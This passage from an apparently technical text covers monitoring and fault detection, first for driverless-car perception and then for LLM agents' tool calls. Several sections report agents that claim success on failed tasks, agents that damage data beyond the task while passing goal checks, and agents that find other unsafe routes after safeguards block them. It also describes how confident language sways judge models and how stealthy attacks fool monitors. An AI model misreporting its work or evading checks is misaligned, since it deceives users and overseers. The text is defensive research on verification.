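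A consistency check treats disagreement between results as a sign of a fault, whereas combining the results into one answer discards the disagreement. The check can compare two sensors, or a module's output with that of a later module, for instance to see whether an object in the camera's list is missing from the combined list. Other checks, such as the flicker assertion for camera footage, compare successive moments, since a parked car shouldn't disappear while it is still in view.

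Some checks need only one module. A car that estimates its movement by matching successive LIDAR scans can test whether it found enough matching points and whether the calculated movement is physically possible. Cheng and colleagues also describe a monitor that records which neurons are active when a network processes its training data, and rejects the network's output if a new image produces an unfamiliar pattern.

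### From failed tests to faulty modules

One failed comparison between a camera and a LIDAR doesn't identify the faulty module, but the results of many tests together often can. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, do this with a diagnostic graph, in five steps:

1. Engineers list the modules, their outputs and the possible faults of each. An output can contain a missing or imaginary object, an object in the wrong place, or an object of the wrong type. Such an error counts as a fault even if the program ran as written.
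2. They write tests and note which of the possible faults each test could reveal.
3. They draw a line from every test to the faults it could reveal, which gives the diagnostic graph. They also add known relations, such as that a detector is at fault whenever its output is.
4. On the road, the vehicle runs all the tests and records which ones pass and which fail.
5. An algorithm looks for the faults that best explain this pattern.

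For example, a camera, a LIDAR and a radar might all face the same pedestrian, with a test that compares each pair of sensors. If the camera misses the pedestrian, both tests that involve the camera fail, and the test between the LIDAR and the radar passes. These results could be explained by one fault in the camera's output, or by two faults if the LIDAR and the radar both reported the same nonexistent pedestrian. The simplest algorithm chooses the explanation with the fewest faults.

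Real tests are unreliable, so a second algorithm uses probabilities. Let $f_i$ be 1 if fault $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The fault makes the test fail with probability $p_{d,i}$, and the test can also fail without it, with probability $p_{a,i}$. The probability that the test passes is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}\,(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i}$$

Suppose each sensor's output is wrong 5% of the time, $p_d$ is 0.9 and $p_a$ is 0.02. For the pattern above, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 95% that only the camera is at fault, and 3% that nothing is wrong and both failed tests are false alarms. The probability that the LIDAR and radar both reported a pedestrian who wasn't there is only about 0.05%, but this depends on a faulty LIDAR and a faulty radar rarely agreeing.

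Antonante and colleagues also calculate how many simultaneous faults a graph can always identify. For the graph in their main experiment, the number is five if every test fails whenever any of the faults it checks for is present. It drops to three if a test may pass when all of those faults are present at once, as when two detectors miss the same object. It is zero if a test may pass despite any fault, though such tests are the easiest to build.

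### Tests on the Apollo driving software

The experiment used Apollo 7, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The researchers monitored four modules: detectors for the camera, LIDAR and radar, and the module that combines their results. For each of the six pairs of outputs, three tests compared the number, position and type of detected objects. The vehicle ran all 18 tests every 0.3 seconds in difficult scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck or a truck lying on its side in the lane.

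The probabilistic algorithm correctly labelled 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. It was more accurate for outputs (96.7%) than for modules (83.0%) because the tests compare outputs directly, while the algorithm has to infer which module is faulty. Most possible faults are absent most of the time, so high accuracy is easy to reach. According to Antonante and colleagues, 85% of the faults the algorithm reported were real, but it found only 67% of those present.

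A much simpler rule was almost as accurate. When two outputs disagreed, it attributed the fault to the sensor that engineers had ranked as less reliable, and it labelled 92.4% of the possible faults correctly. On the easier task of detecting whether any fault existed, raising an alarm after any failed test was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic algorithm, which sometimes misclassified a real failure as a false alarm. The probabilistic algorithm is therefore useful for finding the faulty part, but a system that only needs to know whether to slow down may do better with the simple alarm.

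In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At its speed of 8.43 metres per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten further runs in different light and weather, the alarm came on average 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The monitor was not connected to the brakes, so these figures measure only the time available to act.

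The alarm also stopped for a while as the car got closer, because the deer had left the radar's field of view and both the camera and the LIDAR missed it. Their lists of detected objects agreed, so every test passed. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would take earlier detections into account, since an animal that leaves the radar's view is unlikely to have vanished.

The tests can also misidentify a fault. The test for missing objects compares only the number of objects in two lists. If a pedestrian and a cyclist are present, but the camera detects only the pedestrian and the LIDAR detects only the cyclist, each list contains one object and the test passes. The position test would probably fail, because it would match the pedestrian with the cyclist, and the diagnosis would be one misplaced object rather than two missed ones.

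### Bad weather or a real fault

A working camera may miss pedestrians in heavy rain, but if it misses them on a clear day, its lens may be scratched. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini (2026), in *Meets Expectations*, separate the two cases with a Bayes net, a graph of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Their net links rain, fog and lens scratches to image contrast, and links contrast and electronic noise to the detection rate.

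A small example shows how this works. Suppose that 2% of robots have a scratched lens and that it is raining heavily 10% of the time. Either condition makes a low detection rate 80% likely, and without them it is 1% likely. The probability of a scratched lens is then:

| What the robot knows | Probability of a scratched lens |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| The detection rate is low | 16% |
| The detection rate is low and it is raining heavily | 2% |
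| The detection rate is low and it is not raining heavily | 62% |

The rain fully explains the low rate, so the rate is no longer evidence of a scratch. The lens may still be scratched, but the robot has to wait for better weather to find out. Borth and colleagues warn that a change of season can also hide a fault. If a lens slowly deteriorates while the weather improves, the detection rate may hardly change.

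The same reasoning can separate a faulty camera from an unsuitable detector. In one example, the detection rate is too low, although the rain is within the range that the vehicle should be able to handle. An inspection has ruled out heavy scratches, and experiments have shown how much contrast the detector needs. From this information, the net calculates that more than 53% of the images have too much noise, which points to the lens or the image processing. In another example, the images are good enough but the detector still misses pedestrians. The remaining explanations are that the detector needs better images than its engineers expected, or that its training data lacked certain kinds of people, such as children.

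All of this requires a detection rate, but a vehicle on the road can't count the pedestrians it has missed. Borth and colleagues therefore check detections in hindsight. If the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, the software looks back at the images from 20 metres. If the camera should have detected the same pedestrian there but did so only intermittently, its range has shrunk. This check needs no separate record of who was there, but it misses anyone the camera never detected. Comparing vehicles in a fleet can fill part of that gap, because a camera that reports far fewer pedestrians than others on the same streets probably has a fault.

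The paper illustrates the method with worked examples and simulated images but gives no false-alarm rate. The method needs a measurement of the rain that doesn't come from the camera under test, because a scratched lens could make a dry street look rainy.

### Perception that predicts its own inputs

Some engineers add a guard, a simple program that checks each planned movement before the vehicle carries it out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that such a guard usually relies on the perception system's picture of the surroundings. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, the guard will approve a path that would hit her.

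Bloomfield and Rushby discuss two remedies. The first is a guard with its own simple sensor, like the radar in automatic emergency braking. Engineers can test and analyse such a guard thoroughly, but it may brake hard unnecessarily or cause a rear-end collision. They therefore suggest a second remedy, which is to add another perception system between the main one and the emergency brake. If the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box that the car can drive over, the added system might treat it as a possible hazard and change lanes early, so that the emergency brake doesn't have to act.

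The other remedy changes how perception works. Most systems start from an image and work out which objects could have caused it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this inherently difficult, because it reasons from effect to cause. It also gives the latest image priority over everything the system has already learned about the scene. They propose the reverse order, which many scientists believe the human brain uses:

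1. The system predicts its next sensor data from its current picture of the surroundings.
2. It compares the prediction with the data that arrive.
3. If the difference is small, it adjusts the picture slightly to reduce future errors, much as a Kalman filter corrects its estimate.
4. If the difference is large, it treats this as a "surprise" and starts a slower process that examines the situation more carefully or tries a different model.

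For example, the delivery robot's picture might include a pedestrian three metres ahead. If the detector misses her in the next image, a conventional system may drop her from the picture. A predictive system predicts where she should appear in the image, so her absence produces a large error that needs an explanation. She may have stepped behind a van, or the earlier detection may have been false.

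The learned world models that monitor robot arms also predict images, but they use the prediction error to detect when the robot is failing at its task. Here the error tests the robot's picture of its surroundings, and the test runs all the time, even when the robot is only watching.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose this but report no experiments. Balancing prediction against data is likely to be difficult. A system that gives too much weight to its predictions may dismiss a faint outline on a dark road as noise because it predicted an empty road, while one that gives them too little weight loses the benefit of prediction. A wrong picture can also predict the data well. For example, the wheel sensor on the robot with the wrong tyres gives exactly the predicted reading.

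### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped briefly and then drove on about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation report that includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her. It would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was when she landed in its lane. After the impact, the taxi acted on a wrong picture of the collision.

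When the taxi detected an impact, its software looked up where the nearest tracked object had been just before. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the LIDAR sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore had an inaccurate position for her and classified the impact as a side collision. Its rule for a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

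The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software concluded that the taxi had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Both errors were in the taxi's picture of its surroundings. Exponent found no evidence that a broken sensor, a computer failure or a software fault had contributed, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have detected either error.

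The taxi nevertheless recorded several signs that the picture was wrong. The times in this table are relative to the impact:

| Time | What the taxi's sensors and software recorded | What the taxi did |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 s | Something occupied the space in front of the taxi | Began to brake and steer slightly to the right |
| 0 s | Impact, classified as a side collision | Continued to brake |
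| 0.23 s | The anti-lock brakes activated as the left front wheel ran over the pedestrian | Continued to brake, and stopped at 1.78 s |
| 1.83 s | The taxi was not yet in an acceptable place to stop, according to the map | Started to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Traction control activated because the pedestrian's body resisted the movement | Continued to pull over |
| 5.8 s | The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others | Began an immediate stop, and came to rest at 8.8 s |

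The earliest contradiction was between two parts of the taxi's software. One part braked for something in front of the taxi, and a quarter of a second later another part recorded an impact at the side. Comparing the two could have cast doubt on the side collision before the taxi stopped.

Comparing current detections with earlier ones might also have helped. The taxi had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact and tracked her as she crossed the street. After the other car hit her, the tracking became intermittent, and an unknown object appeared in the taxi's path. A system that kept a record of her would have had to account for where she had gone. In the deer experiment, too, the system lost track of an object for a few metres of the car's approach, although one sensor had already detected it.

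The wide-angle camera on the left side also showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. A person hit from the side would normally fall away from a moving car, so legs that stayed beside the same wheel as the taxi moved were strong evidence that she was underneath.

The anti-lock brakes and traction control are weaker evidence on their own, because ice or a pothole can also activate them. But just after a collision, a person under the car is a far more likely cause than usual. The anti-lock brakes activated 1.6 seconds before the taxi started to move again, so a computer would have had enough time to compare the event with the supposed side collision. Traction control activated only once the taxi was dragging her.

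The taxi finally stopped because it compared the rotation of its wheels and one seemed to have a fault. According to Cruise's report, the accumulated difference in rotation put the taxi into a "degraded state", a category for malfunctions in the vehicle itself. The taxi's picture of its surroundings still had no pedestrian under the car.

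## Checking what software agents actually did

The delivery robot and the Cruise taxi could only estimate the state of their surroundings from sensors. A software agent can often check its results more reliably, because many of its actions change a database record that it can look up afterwards. Agents that skip this check rely on the reply to their request, which can be wrong.

### How an agent can report a refund that never happened

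An online shop might use an agent built on a language model to handle refunds. The model can't change the shop's database directly, so it writes a request, such as "refund order 17", and a program called a tool carries it out and returns a short reply. The model uses that reply to generate its next request or its final message to the customer.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by the action $a$, the reply $r$, and the state of the environment before and after, $S$ and $S'$. The agent receives only $r$. They list four situations in which it can end up with a wrong picture of $S'$:

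- The request times out, but the server has already carried it out.
- The change has happened, but the copy of the database that the agent reads doesn't show it yet.
- The tool completes only part of the action, sometimes with a reply that indicates success.
- Another program has changed the record since the agent last read it.

A silent failure is one that produces no error, such as a reply of "refund processed" when no refund was made. False success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. A silent failure can lead to false success, but false success also occurs when an agent never sends the refund request and still tells the customer that the money is on its way.

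*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents falsely claim success in tau2-bench, a public test with simulated customer-service conversations. Agents from eight model families left the final database wrong in 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and 616 of those failures (36%) ended with a false claim of success. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but this reasoning mostly consisted of arguments that the request should have worked, not checks of whether it had.

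False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. Advani only hypothesizes that this second check lowered the rate, because the telecom tasks differ in other ways too. In AppWorld, a test with simulated email, payment and shopping apps, the agent claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs where it gave an explicit verdict. That figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o.

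Robots controlled by language models have the same problem. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared the models' claims with the state of a simulated world, and every model that failed any task reported some of its failures as successes.

### Checking a refund step by step

To find out whether a refund happened, the agent, or a program that wraps its tools, can check a postcondition. For order 17, which cost €40, the check has four steps:

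1. Before the action, it records how many refunds the order has and for how much. Without this record, a €40 refund from last week could pass for the new one.
2. The agent sends the refund request.
3. The check reads the payment records separately and ignores the tool's reply.
4. It compares the two readings and returns true, false or unknown.

The postcondition is that order 17 has exactly one new refund, for €40. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that a check that only confirms a record exists will pass even when the tool has completed only half of the work.

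Suppose that a new refund can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the payment records:

| Tool's reply | What the payment records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund processed | One new refund of €40 | True |
| Timeout | One new refund of €40 | True |
| Refund processed | One new refund of €4 | False |
| Refund processed | No new refund after 2 seconds | Unknown |
| Refund processed | No new refund after 60 seconds | False |

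None of the results depend on the reply. If the agent had relied on it, in the second row it would have repeated a refund that had already worked, and in the last row the result would have been a false success.

A reading is only an estimate of the true state. If a shop's order system shows a refund but the payment company never received the instruction, checking the order system will confirm the refund even though the customer gets no money. The payment company's records are better evidence because they are less likely to contain the same error as the tool.

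### When the result is unknown

Large databases often keep several copies of their data and update them one after another, so a reading shortly after a change may return old data. If the check returned false after two seconds, the agent would request the refund again, and the customer might be refunded twice, receiving €80. If the check returns "unknown" instead, the agent waits and reads again. It can conclude that the refund is missing only after the longest normal delay has passed, so someone has to know how long that delay is.

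A false report of failure can also lead an agent to damage correct work, according to *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026). The paper tests for harms that include restoring an older, defective version, redirecting something to the wrong destination, and making further changes that build on the first mistaken correction.

An agent can repeat a request more safely by attaching an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at one action. A service that supports these keys carries out at most one request with each key. If a first refund request was only delayed, sending another with the same key will not cause a second refund.

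The check must only read data, so that it can run as often as necessary without changing anything. If it tested for the refund by requesting it again and looking for an "already refunded" error, it would issue the refund if it was missing and might pay twice if it was merely late.

### Refunding order 18 as well

If an agent is asked to refund order 17 and also refunds order 18, the postcondition for order 17 can still be true because it doesn't cover order 18. Detecting the mistake requires a second check that nothing else changed.

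*Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, implements such a check by comparing the whole database before and after the task. Every difference must match a change that the task requires or lie in a field that the check ignores, such as a timestamp. For the refund, the comparison might give:

| Record | Before | After | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 17, amount refunded | €0 | €40 | Required by the task |
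| Order 17, last updated | 10:02 | 10:05 | Ignored field |
| Order 18, amount refunded | €0 | €25 | None |

If $R$ is the set of required changes, $F$ the set of possible changes to ignored fields, and $\Delta$ the set of changes that actually happened, the two checks together are

$$R \subseteq \Delta \subseteq R \cup F$$

The left half is the postcondition, which holds if every required change happened. The right half holds if nothing else changed. The extra refund for order 18 is in $\Delta$ but not in $R$ or $F$, so the right half fails.

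Checking only whether an agent reached its goal can miss most of this damage. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused damage in 20 runs of one task, and 18 of those runs passed the test's own check. In all 18, the agent left the status field alone and edited something else, such as the description or the closing notes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its own scoring, which would pass an agent that creates the requested record twice.

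Comparing only the first and last states can miss changes that an agent made and then reversed. If the agent refunds order 18 and then cancels that refund, the amounts may match again, but the customer may already have received an email about the refund. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore replays every successful change an agent made and checks each one against a list of what the user authorised.

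A live shop is also harder to check than a test environment, because other customers and employees change the database at the same time. Comparing the whole database would attribute their changes to the agent. A log that records who made each change avoids this, as long as the agent has its own account and the log covers every system it can reach.

### Checking before a retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested postcondition checks with an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The researchers simulated the tools and added faults at random. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the server had received them. The baseline agent immediately repeated any call that appeared to fail. The agent with postcondition checks first checked whether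 the call had worked and repeated it only if it hadn't. Each agent made 25 runs at each fault level.

| Task and fault level | Success, immediate retry | Success, check first | Duplicates, immediate retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
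| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The duplicate columns give the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action that should have happened only once. The baseline also had no idempotency keys, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the check. In a separate experiment on the customer task, immediate retry succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking without a retry in 80%, and checking followed by a retry in 72%. The check therefore helped, but there is no sign that retrying after it helped further.

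The table also includes a case where the postcondition was met despite a mistake. At the highest fault level, the checking agent succeeded in every customer run, yet a fifth of those runs had duplicates. Both figures can be right, probably because the postcondition the researchers give for this task covers the account's status and activation date but not the number of messages.

The published procedure has two further gaps. It runs the check only after an ambiguous reply, so it misses any action that failed but returned "success". It also reports a failure if the result is still unknown when the attempts run out, even though the action may have worked.

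### Checking before the action

A postcondition check detects a wrong refund only after the money has been sent. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, place the check before the action. They studied tau2-bench's airline tasks, in which the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the airline's policy forbids it, because the policy appears only in the agent's instructions. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

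The researchers wrote four "gates", short programs that read the proposed request and the current database, then allow the request or reject it with a reason. One gate tests whether the fare, the timing and the insurance permit a cancellation. In 250 runs, the gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 runs showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

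Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 requests, none of them part of the correct solution. The baggage gate blocked 42 requests, 40 of which were necessary. Similar gates brought no measurable benefit in the retail tasks, where the tools already enforce the shop's rules.

The gates were especially useful against false information. In one task, the simulated customer lied to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gates work only for rules that a program can check using the database, and they don't help the agent find a permitted alternative. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

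The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) describes a study in which this problem was much worse. The safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents then found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without taking an unsafe action. The survey cites only this one study for the result.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks an agent's command-line commands for faulty syntax, programs that aren't installed, and options that the installed program doesn't accept. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. The first two checks raised no false alarms. They caught half of the errors because half of the test errors were of those two kinds. The errors were artificial, and the 42 commands from a real model were all valid, so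 the detection rate in practice is unknown.

The same paper shows how a request can include its own check. An agent that edits a program can specify the lines to replace by number or by quoting their current text. If someone inserts a line higher up in the file, the numbers refer to the wrong place, and in the tests 99.1% of such edits silently damaged the file. When the agent quotes the text, the edit fails with an error unless the file matches the quotation exactly. No edit of this kind silently changed the wrong place. Approximate matching also accepts text that is close to the quotation. A stricter version of it made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but carried out only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a looser version.

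Althoubi didn't measure whether agents with these checks complete more tasks. The checks also can't detect when a valid command is the wrong action, such as one that deletes the wrong folder.

### Detecting a failure and completing the task

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) measured detection and task completion separately. Their monitor learns properties of normal tool results from earlier runs, for instance that a price is always positive. When a result breaks one of these properties, the monitor attaches a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent can ignore the note.

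On difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a test with faulty tools, the monitor detected 79.6% of the silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of normal results. Four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families then attempted 80 tasks each, completing 10.9% without the monitor and 28.1% with it.

The list of other tools was what helped. When the researchers removed it and left only the warning, the agents did no better than without a monitor, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Other tests also showed that detection alone isn't enough:

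- In simulated retail tasks, notes about an impossible order status raised completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks, but notes about payments that didn't add up left it at 35 of 50.
- In AppWorld, the monitor raised an alarm in all 32 runs with a fault, but the agent completed 25 tasks with or without it. It could complete most of them despite the fault.
- With faults modelled on real incidents, the monitor detected only about 46%, and completion didn't change. It caught 83% of errors in structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text.

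### Withholding a result that fails an exact check

A tool can also return wrong information without changing anything. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that 11 of 15 public research databases silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request. For example, some databases ignored a search filter if its name was slightly wrong and returned a count up to 691 times too large.

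Their system, SilentGuard, detects ignored filters with two additional queries. Suppose that a catalogue holds 120 human samples, of which 30 are blood. The number of human blood samples plus the number of human samples that aren't blood must equal the number of human samples:

$$N(\text{human, blood}) + N(\text{human, not blood}) = N(\text{human})$$

In a working database, the blood and non-blood counts add up to the total (30 + 90 = 120). A database that ignores the blood filter returns 120 for all three queries, and the check fails because 120 + 120 is not 120. The check doesn't require independent knowledge of the right answer.

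When a count fails this check twice, SilentGuard withholds it from the agent. Dip and colleagues compared this with other responses, using seven openly available models and a simulated catalogue:

| Response to a suspect count | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| A language-model judge advises, without the extra queries | 71.7% | 80.7% |
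| The same judge advises, with the extra queries | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| The check attaches a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| A warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| The judge has the extra queries and its verdict blocks the count | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Detecting a fault again often failed to change the agent's answer. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, also gave wrong answers in 70.2% of the runs with a fault when they had no guard, and in 0.5% with SilentGuard.

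This improves safety but not task completion. Under faults, the seven models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because they almost always answered that the count couldn't be determined. The 1.7% figure applies only to faults that break the equation. On six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote later, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers halved.

Agents could recover when the alarm identified their mistake. In tests on nine real databases with slightly wrong documentation, correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of this gain came from a simpler check that rejects any filter name missing from the database's published list. The agent could then presumably look up the right name. Dip and colleagues also list, but did not test, a check that reads a record back after writing it.

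### Exact readings and language-model judges

A second language model can judge whether an agent succeeded by reading the transcript of the run instead of the database. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench. The best one rated a false success as more suspicious than a real success 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the full task specification didn't help. The judges were released in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

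The judges seem to have responded to confident language. They usually rated an agent that admitted its failure as more suspicious than one that falsely claimed success. The best judge scored 64% without the agent's closing message and 58% with it.

A statistical classifier that counts words and short phrases ranked the runs correctly 83% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani also reports that, when flagging a tenth of the runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes in them.

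The classifier doesn't read the database either. It learns which phrases tend to accompany false claims, and its ranking was right only 69% of the time when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks. In the example above, about half of its alarms were false, as expected when failures are rare. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs people should review, and comparing claims directly with the database where mistakes have serious consequences.

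An exact check of a system's state doesn't depend on how confident an agent's message sounds, but someone has to specify the expected result. Many systems can combine such checks with review by a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents that revise their own instructions. Fixed checks run before a language model reviews a change, and if the checks reject the change, it stays rejected even if the model approves it.

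### Tasks without an exact postcondition

A program can check some requirements of a summary exactly, even though no database query can establish that the summary is good. The file must exist, it must be under 300 words, every number and name in it must occur in the original report, and the original must be unchanged. These checks take little computation and catch an agent that wrote nothing or overwrote its source.

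A summary can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. If a report states that sales rose by 5% overall but fell by 20% in Europe, the sentence "Sales in Europe rose by 5%" contains only numbers and names from the report. Detecting the error requires a reader who understands both texts. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues suggest using a language model to catch such errors but didn't test one. Given Advani's results, the model should receive the original report and the summary, without the agent's own account of how well it did.

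Two careful judges might disagree about whether a summary emphasises the right points, because that depends on what its reader needs. In such cases, the agent can report which exact checks passed and leave the rest for the user to judge. If a written postcondition describes the wrong goal, the result can pass every check and still not be what the user wanted.

### The cost of extra readings

Checking a single refund adds one reading before the action, at least one afterwards, and sometimes a 30-second wait. SilentGuard needs up to two more queries for each condition in a search. Its runs with a fault took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 47.2 seconds for a language-model judge, but used more text. Althoubi's command check typically takes less than 3 milliseconds once it has loaded a program's list of options.

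Panthi and Abdelfattah found that adding a second language model cost much more than using their monitor and helped less. The monitor's notes added 7% to the cost of running the agent and raised completion by 15 percentage points. A second model that reviewed each request before the tool ran added 498% to the cost and raised completion by about 4 points. The researchers had adapted that reviewer from another paper, though, and a better-tuned version might do better.

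Comparing a whole database before and after every action is practical in a small test environment but rarely in a large company. The shop could instead check each refund and cancellation, review the agent's log of changes every few minutes, and skip drafts that a person will read anyway. A refund for order 18 would then show up within minutes, possibly before the payment company has sent the money.

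## Failures that cause no visible deviation

Suppose a customer wants a refund for order 17 but types 71. The agent refunds order 71, the payment records show the refund, and every check passes. All the methods described so far can miss such failures because the actual state matches the expected one. This has four possible causes: the fault may leave no trace of its own in the measurements, the expectation and the observation may contain the same error, the desired state may be wrong, or each deviation may be too small to trigger an alarm while the effects add up.

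### Faults that leave no trace of their own

The delivery robot might have one temperature sensor on its motor and another on its battery. Hot weather warms both by the same unknown amount $d$. If a fault of size $f$ also occurs, the readings differ from their normal values by

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} d + \begin{pmatrix} F_1 \\ F_2 \end{pmatrix} f$$

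where $F_1$ and $F_2$ describe how strongly the fault warms the motor and the battery. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the weather:

| Fault | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $y_1 - y_2$ | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn motor bearing | 1 | 0 | $f$ | Yes |
| Failed fan that cools both parts | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Burnt-out warning light | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The light affects neither sensor. The fan affects both, but its failure looks exactly like a hot day.

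Sheikhi and colleagues give a general condition for detecting a fault. Let the matrix $H$ contain the effects of everything unknown but normal, and let $F$ contain the effects of the fault. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. A fault is detectable if adding its column creates a new direction:

$$\text{rank}\,[\,H \;\; F\,] > \text{rank}\,H$$

The rank rises from 1 to 2 for the bearing but stays at 1 for the fan and the light. If a machine's state changes over time, the matrices must also describe how each effect develops, but the condition has the same form.

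Engineers can use this condition to choose the robot's sensors before they build it. A third temperature sensor on the outside, away from the fan, would respond to the weather but not to the fan. The fan's column would then be (1, 1, 0) and the weather's (1, 1, 1), so the rank would rise to 2. Detecting the broken light would require a sensor for its current or brightness, because no number of temperature sensors would reveal it.

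The condition ignores noise. If the fan's failure warms the motor by 3 degrees and the battery by 2.9, the fault is detectable in theory, but sensors accurate to half a degree can't measure the 0.1-degree difference. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) describes such overlaps by an angle. If the smallest angle between the possible effects of a fault and those of other causes is zero, no calculation from the measurements can isolate the fault in that state. In the temperature example, the angle to the weather's effect is 45 degrees for the bearing, zero for the original fan, and about 1 degree for the slightly uneven fan.

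A fault hidden in one state may be visible in another, so the robot can also probe for it. It could switch the fan off for five minutes and then on again. The motor and battery would warm up and then cool down if the fan worked, but switching a broken fan would have no effect.

Probing can still give the wrong diagnosis. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the probability assigned to the true fault approaches 1 as the evidence grows. Two of these conditions are that the true fault is among the hypotheses and that no false hypothesis predicts the same observations. A blocked air vent, for example, would make the fan just as ineffective as a broken motor would. If the robot's list includes only a healthy fan and a broken one, it could assign a probability close to 1 to the broken fan when the vent is blocked and the fan works.

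### Errors in both the expectation and the observation

When the robot has the wrong tyres, its wheel sensor and its model give the same wrong speed, but a camera pointed at the floor reveals the error. A faulty clock can make all three wrong by the same amount. Suppose the motor turns by a fixed angle with each electrical pulse, and one clock times the pulses, the wheel sensor and the camera. If this clock counts only 95 seconds in every 100, the pulses come too slowly and the robot drives at 0.95 metres per second instead of 1.00. Both sensors divide the distance by too short a time, so they still give 1.00, the speed the model predicts.

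A third speed sensor using the same clock would also give 1.00. The warehouse's clock would reveal the error, because a 100-metre trip would take 105 seconds by that clock and 100 by the robot's.

In the extreme case, an attacker controls all of a plant's sensors and actuators. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, point out that such an attacker can move the plant to any state while the residual stays at zero apart from noise. Neither a better threshold nor a better model would help, because the attacker can make the false readings match whatever the model predicts.

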